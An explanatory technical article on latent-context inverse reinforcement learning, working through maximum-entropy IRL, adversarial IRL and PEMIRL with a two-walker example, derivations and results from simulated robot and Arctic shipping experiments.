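# Latent-context inverse reinforcement learning: inferring each person's reward function from shared demonstrations

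## What does it mean to infer a person's reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's goals from a record of their behaviour. It looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring situations and actions, that would explain the person's choices. Most IRL methods fit one reward function to all the records they receive, as if everyone in the data wanted the same thing. Latent-context IRL instead trains one model on many people's behaviour and adjusts the shared reward to fit each person, using a short list of numbers estimated from a few examples of that person's behaviour.

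### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Inferring a reward from behaviour reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a known reward and looks for good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker, called an agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. The state s describes the situation at a given step, and the action a is what the agent does there. The transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state s′. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many versions also discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

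*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied this vocabulary to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each of the more than 300,000 states was a stretch of road, and the actions were the moves available at intersections. The reward was negative and represented whatever mix of time, safety, stress and fuel the drivers were trading off on the way to a destination.

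A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), and the demonstrator is whoever produced it. The record contains no rewards. For example, a taxi's GPS trace shows that the driver avoided a hard left turn, but not how much the driver disliked it. The IRL problem is to infer the missing rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated it formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

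Inferring a reward from behaviour requires assuming that the demonstrator acts, at least roughly, to collect more reward over time. The reward is therefore part of a model of the person. If a driver takes the same road every day out of habit, an IRL method will still describe the habit as a preference for that road.

### Why not copy the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, without inferring a reward. It doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing anything, and with enough data it can predict very well.

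The usual argument for the extra work of IRL is that the environment may change. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ships in the Canadian Arctic, where a route that was safe one season can be hazardous the next because the ice has moved. A copied policy would repeat last year's turns, but a planning algorithm can use a reward function that scores ice, distance and weather to work out a new route for this year's ice. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes a policy as less portable than a reward. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, made a stronger claim, calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

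Economists reached the same conclusion separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so records of past purchases give little evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. One group of economists estimated buyers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes.

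A second motive is that people often cannot write down the reward they have in mind. Someone who can't write a formula for a well-scrambled egg can still scramble one while a robot's cameras record it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations based on it improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24%.

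IRL is not always the better choice. Fu and colleagues concede that it has generally been less efficient than direct imitation. Re-using the learned reward also works only if the method has found the right one, and several rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another.

### From rewards to probabilities

Early IRL methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour was optimal. Ziebart and colleagues saw two problems with this. First, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it explains nothing. Second, real behaviour is imperfect. If someone takes the better road nine times in ten, the tenth choice is not optimal, and there may be no useful reward that makes all ten choices optimal.

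Their answer was to have the model predict probabilities. They described each route by countable features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and required the model to reproduce the average counts in the demonstrations. Many different probability distributions over routes would do so. From these they took the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference that the counts do not call for. That distribution has an exponential form. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, write it for a trajectory τ of T steps as

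p(τ) = (1/Z) × [ η(s₁) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The dynamics term, in square brackets, is the probability η(s₁) of the starting state times the probability of each transition given the action before it. It depends on the environment, not on the demonstrator's preferences. The last factor is the exponential of the total reward along the trajectory. Two equally feasible trajectories with the same total reward are therefore equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as probable. Lower-reward trajectories remain possible, so the model can accommodate a demonstrator's occasional lapses.

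The formula fits best where each action's outcome is certain. Where chance plays a part, it has what Rawat and Rust describe as a risk-seeking bias. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for sure and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average rewards are the same, but the exponential gives extra weight to the higher reward. The gamble's weight is ½e⁰ + ½e², or about 4.2, while the sure thing's is e¹, or about 2.7, so the formula predicts that people will gamble 61% of the time. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the person's choices and predicts 50%. The two versions give the same predictions when outcomes are certain, as on a road map or a walking route.

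The normalising constant Z is the sum, over every possible trajectory, of the dynamics term times the exponentiated reward. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit the reward, the method maximises the log-probability of the demonstrations, which amounts to maximising their average total reward minus log Z. Subtracting log Z stops the method from improving its score indefinitely by raising the reward of everything. For example, raising the reward of a road that nobody takes increases Z and so lowers the score. The method therefore improves its score by raising the reward of what people did relative to what they could have done but did not.

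Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour is difficult because they could have acted in so many other ways. On the Arctic study's map of hexagonal cells, a ship can stay put or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells, so it has up to seven actions at each step. Twenty steps allow up to 7²⁰ sequences of actions, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, and the study included voyages of up to 512 steps.

For moderate problems there is a way round. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that the sum for all paths out of one state can be built from the sums for the states one step further on. If each action leads to a known next state s′, then

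Z(s) = Σₐ exp( r(s, a) ) × Z(s′)

The computation starts at the destination and works backwards, handling each road segment repeatedly but never listing whole routes. It has to run again each time learning changes the reward. It also requires known dynamics P and a set of states that a computer can enumerate. A robot arm's states can't be enumerated because its joints can take any angle, and in many problems nobody knows the dynamics. The main latent-context methods build on adversarial IRL, which replaces the exact sum with samples from a policy that it trains alongside the reward.

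### Two walkers

Suppose two people regularly walk home from the same place to the same street, in the same weather, and can take either a flat route or a steep one. The recorded state is the same for both walkers. Walker A takes the flat route 90% of the time, and walker B takes it 10%.

There are only two trajectories, so Z is exp(r_flat) + exp(r_steep). It cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

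r_flat − r_steep = ln( P(flat) / P(steep) )

For walker A the ratio is 9 and the difference in reward is ln 9, about 2.2. For walker B the ratio is 1/9 and the difference is −2.2. Behaviour determines only the difference, because adding 10 to both rewards would leave the walker's choices unchanged. Rawat and Rust give the same relation for longer problems, where the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference in value between two actions. An action's value includes the rewards that follow as well as the immediate one.

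If we combine the two sets of walks in equal numbers and ignore who took which, the flat route has a share of 50%, so the ratio is 1 and the difference in reward is ln 1 = 0. The pooled model therefore implies that people do not care about hills, although both walkers do.

The 50% share is correct for the two of them together, but the error matters when the environment changes, and handling such changes was the reason for wanting a reward. Suppose roadworks make the flat route worse by one unit of reward for everyone.

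| | Flat-route share before | Reward difference before | Flat-route share after roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker A | 90% | 2.2 | 77% |
| Walker B | 10% | −2.2 | 4% |
| True average of A and B | 50% | | 40% |
| Pooled model's prediction | 50% | 0 | 27% |

The pooled model now gets even the average wrong. It predicts that a small nuisance will easily sway both walkers, as if they were undecided, but both have firm preferences and only one of them often takes the flat route.

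### Pooled, separate or shared

One response is to accept the pooled reward, which is reasonable where people want much the same thing. Ziebart and colleagues did this in the Pittsburgh study, learning what they called the "collective utility function" of 25 taxi drivers. On trips kept out of training, the route their model predicted matched 79% of the distance driven, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. Cab drivers on the job probably differ less than walkers A and B. Yu and colleagues found that when the demonstrations have clearly different aims, a model without a context learns an "average" reward, like the zero in the walking example.

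The opposite choice is to fit a separate reward for each person. This gives the right answers for A and B but needs a lot of data. If walker A supplies only ten walks, there is a 35% chance that all ten are flat, which makes the ratio infinite and the estimated dislike of hills infinite too. With a hundred walks, the standard error is still about a third of a unit for this one number, and the Pittsburgh model had 22 features to weigh. A single driver covers only part of a city, so a reward fitted to that driver alone rests on little evidence about the rest. The method also cannot use what other people's choices have shown about roads in general.

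Latent-context IRL uses one reward function for everybody, usually a neural network, but gives it an extra input m, so r(s, a) becomes r(s, a, m). The policy also takes m as an input. This m is the latent context, a short vector that differs from person to person. It is called "latent" because it doesn't appear in the data. Nobody labels walker A as a hill-avoider, so the model has to infer something like this from the walks.

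In the example, m could be a single number, the difference in reward between flat and steep, with a value of 2.2 for A and −2.2 for B. This doesn't reduce what must be learned when there are only two routes, but it does when there are many routes and many walkers. Suppose people who avoid one steep path tend to avoid the others too, and nearly everyone dislikes mud. The shared network can learn both facts from all the walkers' data. It then only has to learn a particular walker's attitude to hills, and a few walks may be enough for that. The model can then score paths that walker has never taken.

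A second network, the context encoder, takes one or more walks as demonstrations and returns a probability distribution over contexts, written q(m | demonstrations). A distribution is better than a single value here because three walks are compatible with a range of attitudes to hills. In the Arctic study, the context is a vector of eight numbers, and the encoder returns a bell curve for it. The numbers aren't labelled, so if one of them tracks dislike of hills, a researcher has to discover that afterwards.

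The approach assumes that people differ in a limited number of ways and that the training data cover them. If nobody in the training data cared about dogs, the method will infer an inaccurate reward function for a walker who chooses routes based on where the dogs are, however well the encoder works.

### Training people and new people

Latent-context methods therefore deal with two groups, the training people and new people. The training people's demonstrations are used to set the weights of the encoder, the reward network and the policy, which is the slow, computationally intensive part. The weights normally stay fixed for new people, who are introduced after training. The encoder takes a few of a new person's demonstrations, called the support demonstrations, and returns an estimate of m. The shared reward network, given this estimate, serves as that person's reward function.

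Researchers in this area often use the word "task" for what this report calls a person. The term comes from meta-learning, a related field that studies how to learn new tasks quickly from experience with similar ones. In PEMIRL, Yu and colleagues' method for adding a latent context to adversarial IRL, a context might represent the point in a maze that a simulated agent is trying to reach. The mathematics is the same when the context represents a person's tastes, but a destination is much simpler to infer.

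A fair test has to keep training and test data separate. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained on 134 ships and tested on 41 others, so the model could not score well by memorising particular ships. They also used three voyages from each test ship as support demonstrations and left those three out of the scoring, because otherwise the model would have been tested on voyages its encoder had already seen.

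## How does one adversarial model learn many reward functions?

To improve the reward, maximum-entropy IRL needs only the change in log Z as the reward changes, not the normalising constant Z. Fu and colleagues show that this change is an average over the trajectories that the current reward makes likely, so it can be estimated from samples. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), draws these samples from its policy.

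PEMIRL keeps most of AIRL's method but adds the latent context as an input to every part, so it can learn many reward functions instead of one.

### A reward inside a classifier

AIRL borrows its training scheme from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates examples and a second network, the classifier or "discriminator", learns to tell them from real ones. In AIRL the real examples are the actions in the demonstrations, and the generated ones are the policy's own actions. The classifier's output D is the probability that an action came from a demonstration:

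D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s) )

Here f is a neural network, and π(a | s) is the policy's current probability of taking action a in state s. Training the classifier changes only f, so f has to learn whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. After training, f serves as the reward function.

The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its training signal is log D − log(1 − D), which is high for actions that look like demonstrated ones. Since 1 − D equals π / (exp(f) + π), the two logarithms share a denominator, which cancels:

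log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for some action and the policy takes that action with probability 0.2. Then D = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so the odds are three to one that the action came from a demonstration. The signal is ln 0.75 − ln 0.25 = ln 3, or about 1.1. The right-hand side, ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, is also ln 3.

The term −log π gives the policy a bonus for actions it rarely takes. The best policy therefore spreads its choices as the maximum-entropy model requires, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action.

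Walker A takes the flat route home 90% of the time and the steep one 10%. With equal numbers of demonstrated and generated walks, the best classifier for this one-choice problem has exp(f) equal to 0.9 for the flat route and 0.1 for the steep one. The policy's training signal then depends on how often the policy already takes each route.

| Policy's flat-route share | D for flat | Signal for flat | D for steep | Signal for steep |
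|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.17 | −1.61 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.77 | 1.20 |

The signal favours the flat route below 90% and the steep route above it. At 90% the classifier can do no better than chance, and the difference in f between the routes is ln 9, or about 2.2, which matches the exact calculation. In longer problems, f also reflects how often the demonstrator and the policy visit each state, until the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrator's.

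AIRL still has a reward when training ends because its classifier, D, includes π. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning, used a classifier without π. Once the policy imitates well, that classifier outputs one half everywhere, so its output contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted. AIRL's classifier also ends at one half, but D can equal one half only if exp(f) equals π, so f is then the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy.

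Some code called AIRL leaves out π. In the Arctic shipping study, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues by default trained a plain classifier and used its raw score as the reward. They tested the formula above as a separate "canonical" version. In theory, a plain classifier's score should shrink to zero as the policy improves, so it provides a reward only if training stops before then.

### Adding the context

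Yu and colleagues assume that each demonstration begins with a context m drawn from a population distribution p(m), and that a demonstrator with that context then produces the trajectory τ. They also assume that the available states and actions, the dynamics and the distribution of starting states are the same for everyone, so that only the reward differs. PEMIRL is given only the trajectories, without context labels, p(m) or the transition dynamics.

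The model consists of a context encoder q(m | τ), a reward f(s, a, m) and a policy π(a | s, m). The classifier has the same form as before, except that f and π also take m as input. The aim is for f, given the context inferred from a new demonstration, to have the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's true reward, though the two rewards need not be equal.

This extension can fully satisfy AIRL's objective while ignoring the context. Suppose walkers A and B take the flat route 90% and 10% of the time, and the encoder returns the same context for every walk. The policy then learns to take the flat route half the time, which matches the pooled demonstrations. The classifier can't distinguish the policy's walks from the demonstrations, so D is one half everywhere and training stops. The model has learned one pooled reward for both walkers, just as it would have without the context.

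Yu and colleagues say that a direct extension of AIRL "could simply ignore m". In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, which extends PEMIRL to large interacting populations, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say that it would ignore m. They reason that the other components treat the inferred m as a constant, so maximising the likelihood yields a reward that does not depend on m.

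### Making the context matter

PEMIRL closes the loophole with a term based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here the two quantities are the context and the trajectories that the reward makes likely for that context. Write p_θ(τ | m) for the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories when f, with network weights θ, is the reward. The mutual information is

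I(m; τ) = E[ log p_θ(m | τ) − log p(m) ]

where E means an average over contexts and over the trajectories the reward generates for them. The formula compares how probable the true context is after one sees the trajectory with how probable it was before. If the reward ignores m, the trajectory reveals nothing and the mutual information is zero.

The method cannot compute p_θ(m | τ), so it substitutes the encoder's estimate q(m | τ). The population distribution p(m) is fixed, so the part that depends on it alone drops out of the optimisation. What remains is

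L_info = E[ log q(m | τ) ]

In practice, this means picking a context, generating behaviour from the reward for that context, and checking whether the encoder can recover the context from the behaviour. For the two walkers, a reward that reproduces their habits makes a flat walk 90% likely to be A's. The average log-probability of the right context is then about −0.33. If the reward does not depend on m, the encoder can do no better than chance, and the average falls to ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.37, is the mutual information.

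Maximising L_info alone would exaggerate the differences between A and B. It would reach its maximum of zero if A always took the flat route and B never did. The model therefore has to balance L_info against fidelity to the data. Yu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to state two conditions that a correct model should meet. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

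1. For each context, the trajectories that the reward makes likely should match those of demonstrators with that context: E[ KL( p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m) ) ] = 0, where p_E is the demonstrators' distribution.
2. The encoder should give the contexts that the reward model implies: E[ KL( p_θ(m | τ) ‖ q(m | τ) ) ] = 0.

The objective is to maximise the mutual information subject to these conditions. Yu and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty and give both penalties a weight of one. With that choice the unknown p_θ(m | τ) appears once in the mutual information and once in the encoder's penalty, with opposite signs, and cancels:

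log( p(m) / p_θ(m | τ) ) + log( p_θ(m | τ) / q(m | τ) ) = log( p(m) / q(m | τ) )

The problem then reduces to maximising

−E[ KL( p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m) ) ] + L_info

The KL term is the usual maximum-entropy IRL objective, applied separately to each context, and AIRL can optimize it. The L_info term keeps the model dependent on the context.

The drawback of turning the conditions into penalties is that training can sacrifice some fit to the data for more recognisable behaviour. Suppose we knew who had taken each walk. With both weights at one, the objective is highest when the model has walker A taking the flat route 98% of the time instead of 90%, which inflates the difference in reward from 2.2 to 3.8. Yu and colleagues scaled L_info by 0.1 in all their experiments. In the walking example, that lowers the figures to 92% and 2.4, so some exaggeration remains. The exaggeration matters little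 if the context is a destination, but more if the aim is to measure how strongly someone dislikes hills.

### Replacing the reward's distribution with the policy's

Both parts of the objective involve p_θ(τ | m), which contains the intractable Z. PEMIRL avoids computing Z by sampling trajectories from its policy, and two lemmas give the conditions under which this is valid.

According to Lemma 1, if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy has been trained to optimality on log D − log(1 − D), then running the policy with context m produces trajectories with exactly the distribution p_θ(τ | m). The method can therefore sample from this distribution by running the policy. Each sampled trajectory is already paired with the m given to the policy, so the encoder can learn to infer m from the trajectory by ordinary supervised learning.

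Updating the reward is harder. L_info is an average over trajectories that the reward itself makes likely, so a change in the reward changes which trajectories enter the average. Samples from the policy do not register this, because they stay the same when θ changes. Lemma 2 supplies a gradient, or direction of improvement, that accounts for it:

E[ log q(m | τ) × ( Σₜ ∂f(sₜ, aₜ, m)/∂θ − average of the same sum over trajectories with the same m ) ]

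This gradient update raises the reward of trajectories from which the encoder recovers the context better than average, and lowers the reward of the others. In A's context, the encoder assigns A a probability of 0.9 given the flat route but only 0.1 given the steep one, so the update raises A's reward for the flat route. The gradient estimate is unbiased when the policy is optimal.

Both assumptions matter. Determinism is needed because the basic maximum-entropy formula has a risk-seeking bias. In the earlier gambling example, people gamble 61% of the time under the formula's distribution, but a policy trained on f − log π would gamble 50% of the time, so its trajectories would be samples from the wrong distribution.

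Optimality is harder to achieve. PEMIRL updates the policy a little in each round and then changes the reward, so the policy always lags behind the reward. In the Arctic study, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its destinations far less often than a new policy trained on the finished reward. The lemmas show that the updates go in the right direction when the policy is optimal, but they don't bound the error when it isn't.

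Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also found the information term unstable, because it uses the sum of rewards along a trajectory, which can grow without bound. They limited that sum to between -10 and 10, reduced the term's weight to 0.01 and kept the encoder fixed for the first ten rounds. These changes stabilize training but weaken the only term that links the reward to the context.

### The training loop

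Each round of PEMIRL's training goes as follows:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Run the encoder on one batch to obtain a set of contexts. This stands in for sampling from p(m), which the method doesn't know.
3. Run the policy once for each context, holding the context fixed for the whole trajectory.
4. Update the encoder so that it better recovers those contexts from the policy's trajectories.
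5. Update the reward with the gradient from Lemma 2.
6. Infer contexts for the other batch of demonstrations, and update the reward again so that the classifier better separates these demonstrations from the policy's trajectories.
7. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the classifier's signal.

This training is somewhat circular, since the encoder supplies the contexts it trains on. Yu and colleagues note that these contexts approximate the true population only once the reward and the encoder are trained to optimality. They first trained the encoder together with an imitation policy, which had to reproduce a demonstration using the context the encoder inferred from it, so the encoder already returned informative contexts when adversarial training began.

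The classifier trains on the policy's trajectories from the last 20 rounds as well as the current one, another precaution borrowed from Fu and colleagues. A reward trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones, and a new policy trained from scratch may then exploit the gaps.

The paper's summary of the algorithm gives the policy's signal as log D, but the derivation uses log D − log(1 − D). The difference matters for implementation because only the longer expression equals f − log π, an equality that Lemma 1 depends on.

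The networks are small by current standards, with two layers of at most 128 units each. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor for a simple maze and about 40 hours for a simulated four-legged robot.

### Inferring a new person's reward

For a new demonstrator, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the encoder on the new demonstration and take a context m̂ from the distribution it returns.
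2. Freeze the reward f at that context.
3. Train a new policy on the frozen reward, in whatever environment it will have to work in.

The encoder runs almost instantly. Training the new policy takes longer because it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. If the environment hasn't changed, this training is unnecessary because the shared policy π(a | s, m̂) is already available.

Sampling a single m̂ discards information about the encoder's uncertainty. After one ambiguous walk, two samples could produce reward functions that assign different rewards to hills. A user could sample several contexts and check whether the resulting policies differ.

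### Separating what people want from how they get it

An unrestricted f is a poor reward to freeze because it ends up depending on the environment in which the demonstrator acted. At the end of AIRL's training, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which in reinforcement learning is also the "advantage", or how much better an action is than the typical choice in that state.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a three-state example. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both states lead back to S. The reward is +1 in A and −1 in B, so the best plan is to keep choosing a. A reward that gives +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the two actions were swapped, so that a led to B and b led to A, an agent with the original reward would switch to b, but an agent with the action-based reward would keep choosing a and end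 up in B every time.

To avoid this, AIRL can split f into a reward for states and a "shaping" term. In PEMIRL both depend on the context:

f(s, a, s′, m) = g(s, m) + γ h(s′, m) − h(s, m)

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The function g scores the current state. It does not take the action as input, so it cannot store an instruction such as "choose a". The function h estimates how much reward lies ahead from a state, so h(s′) − h(s) measures whether a move improved the person's prospects. If γ is one, these differences add up along a trajectory to h at the end minus h at the start. The shaping term can therefore account for why each step made sense without changing which route between two given points is best.

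The shaping term h must take the context as an input because people with different tastes expect different future rewards from the same place. At the foot of a steep path, walker B will enjoy the walk ahead and walker A won't. If h were the same for both, g would have to include that difference, and it would no longer represent only what each of them likes.

Fu and colleagues prove that, when the method recovers the optimal f, g equals the true reward and h equals the true value of each state, each up to a constant. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, a true reward that depends only on the state, and states linked closely enough for the data to separate g from h. It covers a single reward function, so in PEMIRL it applies to a given person only if the encoder has found the right context. A later section discusses whether behaviour can determine the reward under weaker conditions.

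A state-only reward also can't directly represent preferences about actions, such as a driver's dislike of hard left turns. The model can represent that dislike only if the state includes the road the driver just came from. Designers therefore have to include everything people might care about in the state.

### One context per trajectory or one per person?

PEMIRL infers a context from one unlabelled trajectory, and that context describes the trajectory rather than the person. Its training data doesn't record which trajectories came from the same person, so the same walker may receive different contexts on Monday and Tuesday.

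That does little harm if the context is a destination, as in Yu and colleagues' maze, because one trip to the goal shows where the goal is. One trip shows a person's tastes less clearly. Chen, Lin and colleagues give taxi drivers' trip preferences as an example of m, but their model also treats each trajectory as an independent draw with its own context. It therefore can't use the fact that several trips came from the same driver.

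Suppose the data are single walks with no names attached, half of them flat and half steep. They could come from the two walkers, who take the flat route 90% and 10% of the time, or from two kinds of walk, one always flat and one always steep. Both explanations predict the data equally well, but L_info is higher for the second (0 against −0.33). The model would then attribute A's occasional steep walk to somebody who loves hills. Longer trajectories reduce the problem, since a single walk with ten junctions can show a mixture of choices.

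A few pairs of walks, each pair known to come from the same person, would distinguish the two explanations. If a randomly chosen walker takes the flat route once, the chance that the same person's next walk is also flat is 82% under the 90%-and-10% explanation and 100% under the always-or-never explanation.

To use such data, the encoder has to read several trajectories at once and return a single distribution, q(m | τ₁, …, τₖ). The design comes from meta-reinforcement learning, the branch of meta-learning that deals with reinforcement learning. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced a probabilistic context encoder for that setting, and Yu and colleagues built on it. The agent in their work knows that all its recent experience comes from one task, and it also sees the rewards, which IRL has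 to do without. Their encoder turns each piece of experience cₙ into a bell curve Ψ over contexts and multiplies the curves together:

q(m | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(m | c₁) × … × Ψ(m | c_N)

The order of the pieces makes no difference, and narrow curves count for more than wide ones. Suppose m is a walker's dislike of hills, and three walks give curves centred on 2.5, 2.0 and −1.0, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. Their product is centred on 1.9 with a variance of 0.44, so the combined estimate is more precise than any single one. The third walk lowers the estimate only slightly because its curve is wide.

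PEMIRL's encoder has to train on groups of trajectories from the start, so that it learns what each trajectory adds. If it trained on single trajectories and its outputs were multiplied afterwards, the product would count the population's distribution several times, because each output already includes it. For example, given three walks that reveal nothing about how a person feels about hills, the encoder would return the population's bell curve for each. The product of those curves would have a third of the variance, as though the walks had been informative.

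Rakelly and colleagues' training also differs from PEMIRL's in limiting how much information the context carries. It penalises the encoder for departing from a standard bell curve, which reduces overfitting to the training tasks. Their agent still uses the context because it needs it to earn the observed rewards. PEMIRL has no observed rewards to keep the context in use, so it needs a term that increases the information.

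Grouped demonstrations can partly replace the mutual-information term. *SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) trained an adversarial imitation method on sets of demonstrations known to share a task. The classifier compared the policy's behaviour with demonstrations of the same task, so the context directly improved its classification, and the encoder learned through the classifier without that term. Although the method yields a policy and no separate reward function, the same grouping would work for IRL.

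The experiments also suggest when several demonstrations are worth collecting. When a simulated robot had to match a target running speed, four demonstrations helped little more than one, since one run already shows the speed. In another task, the robot had to work out a rule for sorting points into two classes, and each demonstration showed only one decision. With up to eight demonstrations as context, the robot chose correctly 68% of the time, against 50% for a version based on behavioural cloning. A person's tastes are probably more like the sorting rule than the running speed, because one walk shows only a few of the choices that would reveal them.

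Vaidheeswaran and colleagues adapted PEMIRL for the Arctic. Their encoder, a recurrent network that reads its input in sequence, turned each ship's support voyages into one context. They kept that context fixed while training a new policy on the frozen reward.

Using one context per person assumes that the person's preferences stay the same across all their trajectories. If walker A avoids hills on workdays but seeks them out at weekends, combining both kinds of walk will give an intermediate context that describes neither. The pooled model makes the same error across different people. Including the day of the week in the state would solve this, because the shared reward could then represent how some people's preferences change at weekends. If the day wasn't recorded, a researcher can still check for the problem by inferring the context separately from different sets of the same person's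 walks and comparing the results.

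## How well does the method do in simulated tests?

Before PEMIRL, IRL for several related tasks worked mainly on small problems. The method in Gleave and Habryka's *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learned a new grid-world task from one demonstration, while single-task methods needed hundreds. On simulated robots, however, Gleave and Habryka found "serious limitations" in the IRL algorithms of the time. A year later, Yu and colleagues got much better results on simulated robots with PEMIRL.

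### The 2019 experiments

Yu and colleagues used four domains in a physics simulator:

- **Point Maze:** a point moves around a barrier to a goal.
- **Ant:** a four-legged robot walks forward or backward.
- **Sweeper:** a robot arm sweeps an object to a goal.
- **Sawyer Pusher:** a model of a commercial robot arm pushes a mug to a goal.

In three of the domains, the tasks differed only in the goal's position, with 100 tasks for training and 30 for testing. Ant had two tasks, moving forward and moving backward.

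Yu and colleagues wrote a reward function for each task, trained a simulated agent on it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and recorded what the agent did. The methods being tested received the recordings without the rewards, and they received only one demonstration of each new task. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could score any policy by its return, the total true reward it collects. Except in Ant, the reward is mostly the negative of a distance, so returns are negative and those closest to zero are best.

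They compared PEMIRL with three other methods: AIRL, Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL. AIRL had no context and was trained on all the demonstrations together. Meta-IL has a context encoder and a policy but learns only by imitation. Meta-InfoGAIL adds a classifier without π to Meta-IL. The comparison with AIRL tests the latent context most directly. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues use the same comparison as a control in their shipping study, because the two models differ only in the context.

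### Copying a new task

The first test measured imitation. Each method received one demonstration of a new task and then had to perform it in an unchanged environment.

| Average return | Point Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Sawyer Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating agent | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| Meta-IL | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
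| AIRL without a context | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Random policy | −51.4 | −56 | −259.7 | −106.9 |

PEMIRL beats AIRL in every test, so the context clearly helps. Pooling demonstrations without it does more harm when the tasks conflict more. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrating agent scores 100, AIRL scores 72 in the maze but only 18 in Ant. A policy that heads for the middle of all the maze's goals probably ends up fairly near most of them, but in Ant a compromise between moving forward and moving backward makes no progress in either direction.

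Learning a reward brings little benefit when the environment is fixed. PEMIRL roughly matches Meta-InfoGAIL in three domains and has a modest lead in Sweeper. Someone who only wanted to copy behaviour in such an environment could use Meta-InfoGAIL, which is simpler.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

The second test was reward transfer, which the imitation methods cannot do well. Yu and colleagues gave each method a demonstration of a new task, then changed the environment but kept the goal. In the maze, they moved the barrier from the left side to the right, so the demonstrated path no longer worked. In Ant, they shortened and disabled the robot's two front legs, so it needed a new gait.

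| Average return | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| *Re-using the old policy* | | |
| Meta-IL | −28.6 | −28 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −29.4 | −51 |
| PEMIRL | −28.9 | −47 |
| *Training a new policy on the learned reward* | | |
| AIRL without a context | −29.1 | −76 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier | −29.7 | −39 |
| PEMIRL | −9.0 | 153 |
| *Expert* | −5.4 | 331 |

PEMIRL's own policy fails as badly as the others, but a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward reaches the goal using the same kind of single demonstration. The advantage therefore comes from the reward, not from a better imitation policy. In videos on Yu and colleagues' project page, the best imitation policy gets stuck against the moved wall, while the new policy goes round it.

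Transfer worked well in the maze, where PEMIRL closed about 84% of the gap between the failed policies and the expert. The disabled ant moved in the right direction but earned less than half the expert's return. Learning from the inferred reward was not much slower than learning from the true one. It took 5.4 million simulated steps instead of 4 million in the maze, and 18 million instead of 15 million for the ant.

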